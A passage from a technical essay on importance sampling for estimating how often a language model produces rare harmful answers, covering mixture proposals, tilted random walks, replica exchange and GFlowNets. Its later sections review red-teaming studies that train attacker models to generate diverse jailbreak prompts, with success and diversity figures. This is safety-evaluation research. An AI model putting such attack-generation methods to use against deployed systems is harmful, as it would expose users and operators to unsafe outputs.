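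| Makes every token half as probable | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.6 × 10¹² | 10 |

Token-level mixing works well if the routes diverge at a single word and the models agree afterwards. It helps little if the models disagree slightly at every token. Angell and colleagues also switch to the unaltered target model after t tokens, which lowers the cap to 1/αᵗ. With α = 0.1 and a switch after five tokens, the cap would be 100,000.

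They state that mixing and switching both reduce the variance of the estimate and keep the KL divergence from the target model to the proposal finite. Finiteness is a weak guarantee, because the divergence can still be large. For 50 tokens and α = 0.1, token-level mixing guarantees a divergence of at most 50 × log 10, or about 115, while whole-answer mixing guarantees at most log 10, or about 2.3.

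One advantage of token-level mixing is that it can produce answers that neither model would often write alone. For example, some harmful answers begin with a refusal and then supply the information anyway. The steered model rarely writes the refusal, and the target model rarely writes what follows it. A token-level mixture might let the target model choose the opening word and the steered model continue, which could make these answers much more common. A researcher can keep this advantage and also keep the weights below 10 by drawing 90% of the answers from the token-level mixture and the other 10% from the plain target model. This adds little computation, since calculating the weights already requires both models' probabilities for every token.

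### A component for each route

A defensive share limits the error from an unknown route. Once the route is known, adding a mixture component that produces it can remove almost all of that error.

In the library example, let one component reproduce the target model's answers on route A and another do the same for route B. Give each 45% of the samples and the target model the remaining 10%. The target model adds almost nothing to the probability of either route, so the weights are:

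- weight on route A ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.45 = 0.000133
- weight on route B ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.45 = 0.000089

The expected estimate is 0.45 × 0.000133 + 0.45 × 0.000089 = 10⁻⁴, as it should be. The per-sample variance is

(0.00006² + 0.00004²) / 0.45 − (10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.56 × 10⁻⁹

With 1,000 samples, this gives a relative error of about 1.2%. Naive sampling would need 64 million samples to match it.

The remaining error comes from chance variation in how many answers each component supplies. Hesterberg recommends fixing these numbers in advance, here at 450, 450 and 100. The estimate would then be almost exact, because the weights are constant within each route in this example. Real weights vary within a route, and if their standard deviation on each route were half their mean, the relative error would be 2.1% with the numbers of answers left to chance and 1.7% with them fixed.

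The shares don't have to be right, as long as no known route gets a tiny one. Giving route A 80%, route B 10% and the target model 10% would raise the relative error from 1.2% to only 3.2%, because the weights correct for the imbalance.

The mixture still rarely samples routes that have no component. Suppose there is also a route C with probability 10⁻⁵, which makes the true total 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The 100 answers from the target model have a 0.1% chance of including it. A typical run would give 10⁻⁴, 9% too low, with an error bar of about 1%.

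### Weighting by the combined density

These results depend on dividing by the probability of an answer under the whole mixture, whichever component produced it. Dividing by the answer's probability under only the component that produced it, then averaging the components' estimates, works much worse.

To see why, suppose we drop the target model's share and draw 500 answers from each of two components. One takes route A almost always and route B with probability 10⁻⁶, and the other does the reverse. If an answer from the first component takes route B, its weight under its own component is 4 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁶ = 40. Under the combined density, its weight is 4 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.5 = 0.00008, because the other component almost always takes route B. Over many repetitions, averaging the separate estimates gives a relative error of about 1,600%, while using the combined density gives about 0.001%.

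A typical run also goes wrong, because the components' separate estimates are 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, and their average is half the true value. Adding them would give the right answer here, but it would count everything twice if both components covered both routes. Using the combined density gives the right answer in either case, so nobody has to know whether the components overlap.

Veach and Guibas introduced this weighting in computer graphics in 1995 under the name "balance heuristic". They wanted to render the reflection of a lamp in a shiny surface. A program can choose random points on the lamp, which works well for small lamps and dull surfaces, or random directions that the surface reflects strongly, which works well for large lamps and polished surfaces. *Multiple Importance Sampling*, a chapter of Veach's 1997 thesis, combines the two and gets good images across the whole range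 of lamps and surfaces. It also explains that averaging with fixed proportions fails because the average has a high variance if one component does.

The chapter proves that no other unbiased way of combining the same samples can be much better. The balance heuristic's variance exceeds that of the best alternative by at most

(1/n_min − 1/n) × p²

where n_min is the smallest number of samples from any component. With 1,000 samples and at least 100 from each component, the worst-case excess corresponds to a relative error of about 9%.

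Owen and Zhou reduced this excess with control variates, quantities whose true average is known in advance. Each component's probabilities sum to one, so the average of qⱼ(x)/q(x) over samples from the mixture should be 1 for every component j. If the average differs from 1, the run has drawn too many or too few of some kinds of answer, and a regression can correct the estimate. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) restates and proves the guarantee that, with the best correction, the variance is no higher than it would be with only the samples from the single best component. The researcher doesn't need to know which component that is.

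The combined density takes extra computation, because every answer needs a probability under every component. With ten language models as components, each answer needs ten passes. This should usually be acceptable, since scoring a finished text is much faster than writing one because the model can process all its tokens in parallel.

### Finding the components in engineering

Engineers who estimate how often a structure fails can sometimes compute where to place the mixture's components. They describe the uncertain loads and strengths with normal distributions, rescaled so that the average case lies at the origin. The failure closest to the origin is then the most likely one and is called the design point. A structure that can fail in several ways may have several design points, each closer to the origin than any other failure nearby, and engineers can centre a component on each.

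A stronger condition can be used to check whether the list of points is complete. For a component centred at a, the weight of a sample x is exp(|a|²/2 − a·x). On the plane through a perpendicular to the line from the origin to a, a·x equals |a|². Beyond that plane a·x is larger, so the weight is less than exp(−|a|²/2). The condition is that every possible failure lies on or beyond the plane of at least one point in the list. Points that together meet this condition are called dominating points, and a mixture centred on them has small weights everywhere in the rare event.

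The earlier example with two tails, Z ≥ 3 or Z ≤ −3.2, has two dominating points, 3 and −3.2. A single proposal centred at 3 had 1.7 million times the variance of naive sampling. An equal mixture of proposals centred at the two points has a variance about 125 times lower than that of naive sampling, and the largest weight in the event drops from more than a million to 0.02. With 1,000 samples, the mixture's relative error is about 6%.

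A search can find the points one at a time. It finds the most likely failure, excludes everything beyond that failure's plane, and repeats until no failures remain. If a small neural network with piecewise-linear units determines what counts as a failure, an exact optimiser can carry out each step, so the search can end with a proof that the mixture covers every failure.

The cross-entropy method can also fit a mixture instead of a single distribution. He and Owen describe earlier work by Cappé and colleagues that uses a cross-entropy criterion to fit both the mixture weights and the components. The proposal can then cover several routes, but only those that appear in the current batch.

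### An oil shortage that can start in any month

Hesterberg's case study shows how separate components can help. A large electricity company in the western United States burned oil only when its other plants could not meet demand, and wanted to know how much oil to store for the winter. Hesterberg simulated a simplified three-month winter with random temperatures, demand, river flow and nuclear output. With the given starting stock, the oil ran out in about 0.3% of winters.

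A shortage can build up in December, January, February, or any combination of the three. Energy left over in one month can't help in another, so no single shift of the random inputs suits every combination. Hesterberg compared two mixtures that each drew half their samples from the original distribution. The simpler one drew the other half from a single shifted distribution. The larger one used seven shifted distributions, one for each combination of months, and set their shares roughly by how likely each combination was to cause a shortage. Of its 500 samples, 117 came from the component for December and January together and one came from the component for February alone.

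Over 1,600 repetitions, the variances compared with naive sampling as follows:

| Quantity | Two components | Eight components |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a shortage | 12 times lower | 55 times lower |
| Average cost of shortages | 26 times lower | 212 times lower |

Separate components therefore reduced the variance for the shortage probability by a further factor of about 4.5. These combinations are not separate routes in the sense used here, because there is a continuous range of cases between a December shortage and one that builds up over two months. Both mixtures included the original distribution, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have performed without this defensive share. Hesterberg warns that the weights of a single shifted distribution have no upper limit even within the shortage region, and that the observed weights may not reveal this.

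### Eight failure regions known in advance

He and Owen tested a rare event in three normal variables that was made up of eight separate regions, one in each corner of the space. Each region was one-sixteenth as probable as the one before, and the total probability was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. They designed their mixture for someone who already knew roughly where the regions were but not how widely to spread the samples. It had 108 normal components, with 12 different spreads at each of nine centres (the eight corners and the origin), plus the original distribution.

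With equal shares for all 109 components and 100,000 samples, the variance was 65 times lower than naive sampling's. He and Owen then used a preliminary sample of 10,000 to choose better shares, which raised that factor to 1,664. Adding control variates raised it only to 1,677. He and Owen also prove that the variance is a convex function of the shares, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a poor local solution.

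The optimised mixture put about 84% of its samples on two components at the most probable corner, which held 94% of the event's probability. This allocation works well for estimating the event's total probability, but a researcher who wants examples of every kind of failure would do better with more equal shares. If the preliminary sample happened to contain no failures from some region, the optimiser could also drop that region's component.

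He and Owen therefore set a minimum of a tenth of an equal share for every component. They prove that such a minimum adds little variance. With 109 components, requiring at least ten samples from each in a run of 100,000 raises the variance by at most about 1.1%. The minimum helps avoid missing a route that carries little of the total probability but still matters.

### What carries over to text

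The same weighting applies to language models, but text lacks the geometry that locates the components. Answers don't lie at measurable distances from an average answer, and no plane separates the failures that a component covers from the rest. The most likely harmful answer isn't a useful centre either, because a route spreads its probability over an enormous number of wordings. A search over text therefore can't prove that every route has a component.

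For text, a component can be any model for which the researcher can calculate the probability of a given answer. It could be the target model with a different instruction added to the prompt, with a different internal direction removed, or after training on examples of one kind of failure. None of these will reproduce a route exactly, as the idealized component in the library example does.

Angell and colleagues already use a mixture when collecting data to choose the steering strength, mixing share and switching point. They draw these settings at random for each answer and weight the answers using the resulting mixture, then select a single combination for the final estimates. Keeping several combinations would be a small change and could help if different settings suit different requests. But every component would still alter the model along the same direction, so the mixture would do little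 for a failure route that this alteration suppresses.

### A random walk under a ladder of tilts

Dorman and colleagues use a full mixture for the final estimate. Their target model was TinyStories-8M, which writes children's stories, and each sample was a 100-token continuation of a fixed opening about a rhinoceros. They studied two scores: the readability index, which is high for text that is hard to read, and the logarithm of the continuation's probability. In place of training proposals, they defined them by tilting the target model towards high or low scores:

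m(x) × exp(−λ φ(x)) / Z(λ)

Here φ(x) is the score, λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. A negative λ favours high scores. The ten strengths used in each direction form a ladder from mild to strong.

Nobody can draw from these distributions directly, so Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, a random walk that physicists developed for sampling the paths of moving systems. Each step works as follows:

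1. Choose a random position in the current text and delete everything after it.
2. Let the target model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new text with probability exp(−λ × change in score), or with certainty if this exceeds one. Otherwise keep the old text.

The target model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the target model also generated the new ending. The method therefore needs only the text of the completions and could work through an ordinary commercial interface that lets the target model continue a partly written text.

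Each walk starts with a mild tilt and moves up the ladder, spending 40,000 steps at each strength. This gradual increase, known as annealing, lets the walk start each stage with text that is already fairly typical of the new distribution. The parallel walks together produced 400,000 samples per strength, or about 8 million for the whole ladder. The researchers discarded the first tenth of each stage, and any strength at which the parallel walks disagreed too much according to the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between walks with the variation within them.

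### Combining the ladder

The samples from all the tilts, together with 200,000 ordinary samples from the target model, form one mixture. Dividing the target model's probability by the combined density gives the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−λⱼ φ(x)) / Z(λⱼ)

where αⱼ is the share of the samples that came from tilt j. This is the balance heuristic again, with a defensive share included. Physicists call the general approach umbrella sampling, because overlapping biased distributions together cover a range that none of them covers alone.

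The constants Z(λⱼ) are unknown, but the weighted samples can estimate them, because each is the average of exp(−λⱼ φ(x)) under the target model. The weights also depend on the constants, so the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) solves for all the constants together, for instance by starting from a guess and updating it until it stops changing.

This works only if neighbouring distributions overlap, because the ratio of their constants can't be estimated if no samples from one tilt are plausible under the next. Dorman and colleagues require an overlap of at least 0.03 between neighbours, and their ladder met this requirement. An overlap of 0 means that samples from one distribution never look like samples from the other.

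### How far into the tails it reached

For comparison, they drew 4.2 million naive samples, which used roughly as many generated tokens as the ladder, about 400 million per score. These left many of the extreme score ranges empty. The ladder filled them and gave much narrower confidence intervals in the tails. In a summary for general readers, Dorman and colleagues say that 8 million generations let them study text with properties expected about once in a hundred trillion samples.

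Naive sampling could not check a figure like that, so its accuracy depends on how well the walks explored. In one of their own tests, doubling the number of steps changed some of the tail estimates by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. They conclude that those values may change substantially with more steps but probably have the right order of magnitude. They also found that the change was often comparable to half the width of the confidence interval, and they recommend running longer walks before adding more walks.

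They repeated the comparison with four other story openings, using half as many steps. The ladder reached further than naive sampling in every tail except the low end of the readability index for one opening. They suggest a different schedule of tilts might help there.

Walks with the strongest tilts towards hard-to-read text often got stuck on text that repeated one syllable endlessly. Almost any new ending would be easier to read, so the acceptance rule would reject it. The researchers capped the readability index at 15, partly to reduce this effect.

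It is also hard for the walk to change the beginning of a text, because it has to cut near the start, which is unlikely in itself, and then loses nearly everything that made the score extreme. Dorman and colleagues note that their samples are probably very correlated for this reason, particularly in their opening words. This matters because the first sentence of an answer often determines its route.

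### Different routes or different strengths

A ladder of tilts on one score applies the same bias at different strengths. Every tilt multiplies a text's probability by a number that depends only on its score, so two kinds of text with equal scores stay in the same proportion as under the target model. This makes a perfect tilt much safer than a trained proposal that has collapsed. But no tilt favours a low-scoring route over a high-scoring one while still making failures common.

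The library question shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose a graded judge gives correct answers 0 and invented sources (route A) 4. Misread questions (route B) get either 3 or 1. Samples drawn exactly from tilts of increasing strength towards high scores would contain:

| Strength of tilt | Route A | Route B if it scores 3 | Route B if it scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (target model) | 0.006% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
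| 1 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 15% | 1.4% | 0.03% |
| 3 | about 90% | 2.9% | 0.007% |
| 4 | 99% | 1.2% | 0.0004% |

If misread questions score 3, a tilt of strength 3 produces about 29 of them in 1,000 samples, enough for a good estimate. But if they score 1, no tilt strength raises their share above about 0.03%. A finer ladder of tilts wouldn't help, because the stronger tilts favour route A even more.

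Even with the more favourable score, a walk on route A is unlikely to reach route B when the tilt is strong. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and the walk is at strength 3. To jump directly to route B, the walk must cut the answer at the start (a chance of 1 in 50), write a false answer by misreading the question (4 × 10⁻⁵), and accept the drop in score from 4 to 3 (5%). That happens about once in 25 million steps, and a walk has only 40,000 steps at each strength. Crossing is easier at weaker tilts, where correct answers are common and the walk can pass through them. But the tilt only increases, so each walk will tend to stay on one route as it does.

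The checks that Dorman and colleagues used could look satisfactory even if every walk were stuck on the same route. Their convergence statistic compares the scores of different walks, and the overlap between tilts also depends only on scores. The confidence intervals would also be narrow, because they come from resampling those walks.

Their experiments give no direct evidence that the ladder lost a route. Most of the repetitive text may be a correct finding, because the model gives such text a surprisingly high probability once it has started repeating. But the researchers didn't sort the hard-to-read stories into kinds and compare the proportions across walks, so we can't tell whether the stuck walks under-sampled another kind.

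One suggested improvement is parallel tempering, which runs walks at different tilts at the same time and occasionally swaps texts between them. A stuck text can then move to a mild tilt, change, and return to a stronger one. This would help the walks cross between routes but wouldn't raise the share of a route that scores poorly.

The ladder needs a different score for that. Dorman and colleagues point out that the score used for tilting can differ from the one that defines the event, and that a yes-or-no verdict works badly because it offers no intermediate steps. For unsafe text, they suggest counting words that tend to appear in it. This count would favour the routes that use those words.

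Separate ladders could cover different routes. For the readability index, one ladder could tilt on characters per word and another on words per sentence. MBAR can combine the samples from both, since the weight formula needs only each tilt's score for every text. For the library question, one ladder could tilt on the number of mentions of books and historians, and another on the number of mentions of the museum. Dorman and colleagues did not test such a combination, and choosing the scores requires knowing or guessing what each route looks like.

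## Methods that search for different routes

A mixture proposal needs a component for each route, and fitting a component requires examples of that route. Naive sampling produces a misread-question answer (route B of the library example, probability 4 × 10⁻⁵) about once in 25,000 draws. Researchers in physics, statistics and machine learning have tried to find such examples sooner, mostly by pushing a sampler away from what it already produces.

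### Swapping states between tilts

Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, runs several random walks (replicas) at once on flatter and sharper versions of the same distribution. Statisticians and physicists invented it independently in the 1990s, according to *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026). *Fast Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2023) explains that a replica on a flatter version moves easily between separate regions, while the replica on the original distribution supplies the samples researchers want.

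From time to time, the algorithm proposes that two neighbouring replicas swap their current states. If the replica for distribution π₁ is at x and the replica for π₂ is at y, the algorithm accepts the swap with probability

π₁(y) × π₂(x) / [π₁(x) × π₂(y)]

or with certainty if this exceeds one. The normalising constants cancel, and the rule leaves each replica's long-run distribution unchanged.

The ladder of tilts that Dorman and colleagues built for children's stories could serve as a set of replicas. Suppose a graded judge gives 4 to answers that invent sources (route A) and 3 to answers that misread the question (route B). Suppose also that a replica at strength 3 is stuck on route A while its neighbour at strength 2 is on route B. The acceptance ratio for swapping their answers is exp(−1), so the algorithm accepts the swap 37% of the time. Without swaps, the stuck replica would jump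 to route B only about once in 25 million steps, because it would have to cut its 50-token answer at the start (1 in 50), write a route B answer (1 in 25,000) and accept the lower score (1 in 20).

Some replica still has to find route B. At strength 0, the walk samples the target model, so it can enter route B at most about once in 25,000 steps. Stronger tilts do better only if near misses on that route also score well, because then the walk can approach it gradually. Otherwise, swapping spreads a discovery up the ladder but does little to reduce the computation needed to make it.

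Researchers often check replica exchange by counting round trips, in which a state travels from the sharpest replica to the flattest and back. A high count is good evidence that states move freely between the replicas, but it doesn't rule out a missing route, since every trip might end on route A. Replica exchange does work on text. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses it to sample better answers from small language models.

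### Penalising places already visited

Metadynamics, which comes from molecular simulation, makes a random walk less likely to return to where it has been. The researcher first chooses a few numbers, called collective variables, that summarise the current state. As *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes it, the simulation periodically adds a small repulsive hill to a penalty V at the current values of those variables. The walk then samples from

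m(x) × exp(−V(x))

up to a constant. Hills pile up wherever the walk lingers, until it moves somewhere new. In the "well-tempered" version, the hills shrink as the penalty grows, so V eventually settles. Because the software records the penalty, it can also correct for it. *METALICA* (2026), which combines metadynamics with replica exchange, pools the samples from every stage and reweights them with MBAR, the method that Dorman and colleagues used for their tilts. *MetaDNS* (2026) adapts the idea to neural networks that sample discrete variables, which are closer to text than the positions of atoms.

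What the penalty finds depends heavily on the collective variables. In the library example, 10% of answers mention a source and 1% discuss the town museum. Suppose the penalty has grown until every group of answers that the variables distinguish is equally common:

| | Target model | Variables count sources and museum mentions | Variable counts sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a source | 10% | 33% | 50% |
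| Answers about the museum | 1% | 33% | 0.6% |
| Route A answers per 100,000 | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| Route B answers per 100,000 | 4 | 133 | 2 |

When the algorithm uses both counts, route B becomes 33 times more common, even though nobody labelled museum answers as risky. When it uses only the count of sources, museum answers fall into the same group as ordinary correct answers, and the penalty makes route B rarer than it is under the target model. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) warns of the same problem in physics, where reducing a complicated system to a few variables makes it hard to judge whether the simulation has missed a hidden barrier.

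Adding variables makes such an omission less likely but spreads the samples more thinly. Six variables with ten values each define a million groups, most of which would contain gibberish or harmless output. Invernizzi and Parrinello (2019), in *Rethinking Metadynamics*, limit how large the penalty can grow so that the simulation doesn't spend time in very improbable regions of no interest.

### Training on what the proposal undersamples

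A different approach is to change how the proposal learns. Midgley, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap* (FAB), train normalizing flows with a measure called the α-divergence, setting α to 2. Minimising it amounts to minimising

Σ q*(x)² / q(x)

which is the proposal's mean squared contribution to the estimate, divided by p². For a perfect proposal this sum is 1. For the collapsed proposal in the library example it is

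0.6² / 1 + 0.4² / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 160,000

This objective penalises a missing route far more than reverse KL does. But a batch drawn from the collapsed proposal again contains no route B answers, so the estimated loss is misleadingly low. When Midgley and colleagues trained a flow this way on its own samples, the flow reached only a small part of the target.

FAB therefore moves the flow's samples before training the flow on them. It uses annealed importance sampling, which applies random-walk steps that lead the samples towards a distribution proportional to q*(x)²/q(x). That distribution is highest where the flow samples too little. In the library example, it would put 99.9998% of its probability on route B. FAB stores the moved samples in a buffer and more often reuses those that the flow still undersamples.

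Midgley and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional target with 40 clouds of points, starting each flow in one small region:

| Training method | ESS rate | Found all 40 clouds | Error in a test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 55% | No | 26% |
| FAB without the buffer | 31% | Yes | 9.4% |
| FAB with the buffer | 62% | Yes | 8.9% |

Samples drawn directly from the target gave an error of 8.6%, so both versions of FAB came close to the best possible result. Anyone who chose by ESS would have preferred the collapsed flow to FAB without the buffer. Midgley and colleagues call the collapsed flow's ESS "spurious".

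FAB also did well on a 22-atom molecule, but text is harder. In two dimensions, a small random step can move a point from one cloud towards another, whereas a few small edits rarely turn a response that invents a source into one that misreads the question.

### Losses that accept samples from elsewhere

Reverse KL has to be averaged over the proposal's own samples, but the log-variance loss can use samples from any distribution. It is the variance of log[q(x)/q*(x)] over those samples, and it is zero when q is proportional to q* across everything the chosen distribution can produce. *Improved sampling via learned diffusions* (2023) points out that researchers can therefore train on paths that the sampler rarely takes, to counteract collapse.

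In the library example, the loss depends heavily on where the samples come from. For nearly all samples from the collapsed proposal, the log ratio is 0.51, so the loss in a typical batch is zero. If half the samples come from each route, the log ratio is 0.51 on route A and −12.9 on route B, and the loss is about 45. But drawing half the samples from route B requires having already found it. When the samples come from the proposal itself, the same paper shows that the log-variance loss amounts to reverse KL with a correction that reduces noise.

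Experiments outside language models have given mixed results for the log-variance loss. In *Transport meets Variational Inference* (2023), the same sampler missed many modes with its default loss and none with the log-variance loss. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* (2025) found the log-variance loss often unstable and got better results from reverse KL with a different gradient estimator, although that version could still collapse if the learning rates were badly tuned.

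Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, use a closely related loss. They build an object step by step, and the aim is to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to a reward R(x). For language models, researchers usually train them with trajectory balance:

[log Z + log q(x) − log R(x)]²

Here Z is a number that the training learns along with q. If the loss is zero for every output, then q(x) = R(x)/Z. Setting R(x) = m(x) h(x) would make q the ideal proposal and Z equal to p, so the training would solve the estimation problem as a by-product. (In practice the reward has to be above zero everywhere, so researchers use a smoothed score in place of a yes-or-no verdict.)

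But a low loss doesn't show that training has succeeded. If q reproduces route A and almost never takes route B, then R(x)/q(x) is 6 × 10⁻⁵ for every answer q normally produces. Z then settles at 6 × 10⁻⁵, the same wrong figure that importance sampling gives with the collapsed proposal, and the loss is practically zero.

*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that a small loss limits the sampling error, but the limit depends on how well the training samples cover the target. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) observes that in practice training can concentrate on modes that are easy to reach. As one remedy, *Avoid What You Know* (2026) trains a second sampler to look for high-reward objects that the main one under-represents.

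Language models trained as GFlowNets can collapse too. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, report that these models' outputs tend to share openings and be biased in length. They attribute this to a weak learning signal for the early tokens and an unrepresentative choice of stored examples. Answers that share an opening will often share a route.

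### Keeping one example per cell

Quality-diversity search makes variety an explicit goal. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive in the form of a grid. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses it to create mathematics problems, describes the steps:

1. Choose the features that should vary, and make one cell for each combination of their values.
2. Place some starting items in their cells.
3. Pick an item from the archive, alter it, and work out the new item's cell and quality score.
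4. Keep the new item if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Then repeat from step 3.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) searches for prompts that make language models misbehave using MAP-Elites, which sorts prompts into cells and keeps the best one in each. A cell might stand for one category of risk combined with one style of attack, as *RainbowPlus* (2025) explains. A mediocre prompt survives if its cell holds nothing better, so the search can't fill up with variations on its best discovery.

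*EliteReplay* (2026) used harmless questions to test whether the extra variety comes from the search or just from generating more candidates. MAP-Elites and plain sampling each made 72,000 attempts. On questions where both found at least two correct solutions, pairs of solutions from the MAP-Elites archive used different strategies, as judged by code structure, 66.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% for plain sampling.

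The grid has the same weakness as collective variables, because it separates only the kinds of item its designer thought of. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by how similar their text is instead of using a fixed grid. This avoids choosing features in advance but relies on similar wording to identify similar failures.

### What red-teaming experiments found

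Most tests of these methods on language models come from red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. An attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier scores the answers. These experiments are about rare inputs, whereas the library question is about rare outputs from a fixed prompt. They show whether a search can cover different kinds of text, but not whether it would find the routes by which one prompt leads to harm.

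Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, were the first to use GFlowNets to search for diverse attack prompts. Their reward combines the toxicity of the target's answers with the naturalness of the prompt, as scored by a reference model. Training has two stages. First, a GFlowNet explores and collects successful prompts. Then a fresh copy of the attacker is trained to imitate these prompts, with each one counting equally.

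An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against Gemma-2b-it, a small open model, but its prompts were almost identical, and none worked on nine of ten other models. The GFlowNet succeeded only 12% of the time after its first, exploratory stage, but it found a wider range of prompts than the other attacker. After the second stage, the GFlowNet succeeded 85% of the time, and 23% to 77% of its prompts also worked on the other models.

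Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, tried to make the training more stable. They remove Z by comparing pairs of prompts, which turns the loss into twice the variance of log[q(x)/R(x)] over the attacker's own samples. They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards and reject prompts that contain very unlikely tokens. To measure diversity, they grouped the successful prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and counted the groups. Each method produced 1,024 prompts:

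| Attacker | Successful prompts | Groups of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 939 | 3 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 960 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 948 | 134 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 677 | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 75 |

PPO and Stable-GFlowNet had almost the same success rate, but Stable-GFlowNet found about 45 times as many groups.

The counts of groups aren't fully comparable, though. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that Kwon and colleagues did not retrain for this target, had only 75 successes, and nearly all of them formed their own groups. It might have found more than 134 groups if it had produced 948 successes. A fairer comparison would count the groups in an equal number of successful prompts from each method.

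Much of the improvement also came from the reward. When the reward included the reference model's probability of the prompt, the ordinary loss found 14 groups and the pairwise loss found 20. Replacing that probability with the check for unlikely tokens raised the counts to 67 and 108. This change clearly helps with finding attacks, but it has a drawback for estimation. The ideal proposal is proportional to m(x) h(x), so a reward that leaves out the probability of the text will produce less even weights.

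### Different wording or a different route?

Red-teaming researchers often measure diversity by the average cosine distance between prompt embeddings, which is large when the prompts have little in common. One problem with this measure is that an attacker can score well even if all its prompts fail. In Lee and colleagues' tests against Llama-2-7b-chat, a PPO attacker with a novelty bonus scored 0.85 and their own method scored 0.68, but none of the PPO attacker's prompts succeeded.

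Even among successful prompts, distance can come mostly from differences in wording. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that prompts from GFlowNet and PPO attackers had fairly high cosine distances but fell into few categories of harm. Three sample prompts from one attacker were rewordings of a single privacy request. Yun and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the prompts' categories instead, which is equivalent to the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories.

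Their remedy resembles metadynamics. After each round, they train the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, so the attacker is no longer rewarded for repeating them. They then restart the attacker from its original state. Diversity by category rose over about five rounds, and the extra training added 6% to the running time.

They also compared the methods without a distance measure. They trained one copy of the target to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts and another to refuse those from Active Attacks. About 31% of the Active Attacks prompts still worked on the first copy, while only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts worked on the second. Rewordings alone would be unlikely to produce so large a gap, because training against one wording usually carries over to close variants. The evidence for separate routes is still indirect, since stronger prompts of the same kind might also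 get past the training.

Updating the target may not be enough to keep attacks varied without also restarting the attacker. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attackers trained against a changing target narrowed later than those trained against a fixed one, but by iteration 24 the two were about equally narrow. Yun and colleagues restart the attacker and pool the prompts from all rounds, which keeps earlier discoveries even if the attacker later narrows.

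A category of harm also doesn't identify a route, because several tricks may work on the same subject and each may work on other subjects too. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports "strategy-level mode collapse", in which attackers satisfy a diversity bonus by rewording a few strategies. It adds a reward for strategies the attacker hasn't used. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) organises its archive by strategy, which makes the results easier for people to read but restricts the search.

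Current evidence suggests that the newer methods find more kinds of successful prompt than plain reinforcement learning does, but counts based on embeddings probably overstate how many distinct ways of failing these methods have found.

### Which samples can be weighted

An importance weight needs m(x) and q(x). Anyone with access to the target model's token probabilities can calculate m(x) for any text, wherever it came from. Whether q(x) is available depends on the search:

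| Search method | Can its samples be weighted? |
|---|---|
| Replica exchange | Yes, after estimating the constants, if the walks have explored enough |
| Metadynamics | Yes, by correcting for the recorded penalty, under the same condition |
| FAB | Yes, because a flow has an exact density |
| GFlowNet language model | Yes, by multiplying its token probabilities |
| Active Attacks | Not the pooled prompts, but yes for new samples from a model trained on them |
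| Quality-diversity search | No |

A MAP-Elites archive keeps the best example in each cell but doesn't record how likely the search was to produce it. An answer on a route with probability 10⁻³⁰ occupies one cell, just like an answer on route B. Counting cells therefore can't estimate p, although the examples are still useful for building a proposal.

### Discovering first and estimating afterwards

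One can combine a search that only discovers examples with a proposal that allows weighting. For a fixed prompt, the procedure would be:

1. Collect harmful answers from several kinds of search, and confirm each with the judge.
2. Group the answers by how they fail, and read some from each group.
3. Train a copy of the target model on each group, so that it produces similar answers.
4. Combine the copies into a mixture, with a share for the target model. Then fix the copies, the shares and the sample size.
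5. Draw new answers from the mixture, weight them by the combined density and average.

*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) follows a similar plan in engineering reliability. Its components learn different failure regions, while an extra, broad distribution searches for regions that none of them covers. After training, the method estimates the failure probability from new, independent draws. For language models, the red-teaming papers above cover parts of the first three steps, but they report success rates and diversity, not failure probability.

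The new draws in step 5 matter because the components have learned from the discovered answers. Suppose route B consists of a million equally likely wordings, each with probability 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and the search found 100 of them. A component trained on those 100 might memorise them. Say it spends half its samples on them and spreads the other half evenly over the whole route. The weights are then:

- for a discovered wording, 4 × 10⁻¹¹ / 0.005 = 8 × 10⁻⁹
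- for any other wording, 4 × 10⁻¹¹ / (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 8 × 10⁻⁵

Averaging the weights of the 100 discovered answers gives 8 × 10⁻⁹, 5,000 times too low. In a new sample from the component, about half the answers are wordings that the search didn't find, so the average is the correct 4 × 10⁻⁵. Memorising the discovered answers makes about half the new samples useless but doesn't bias the average.

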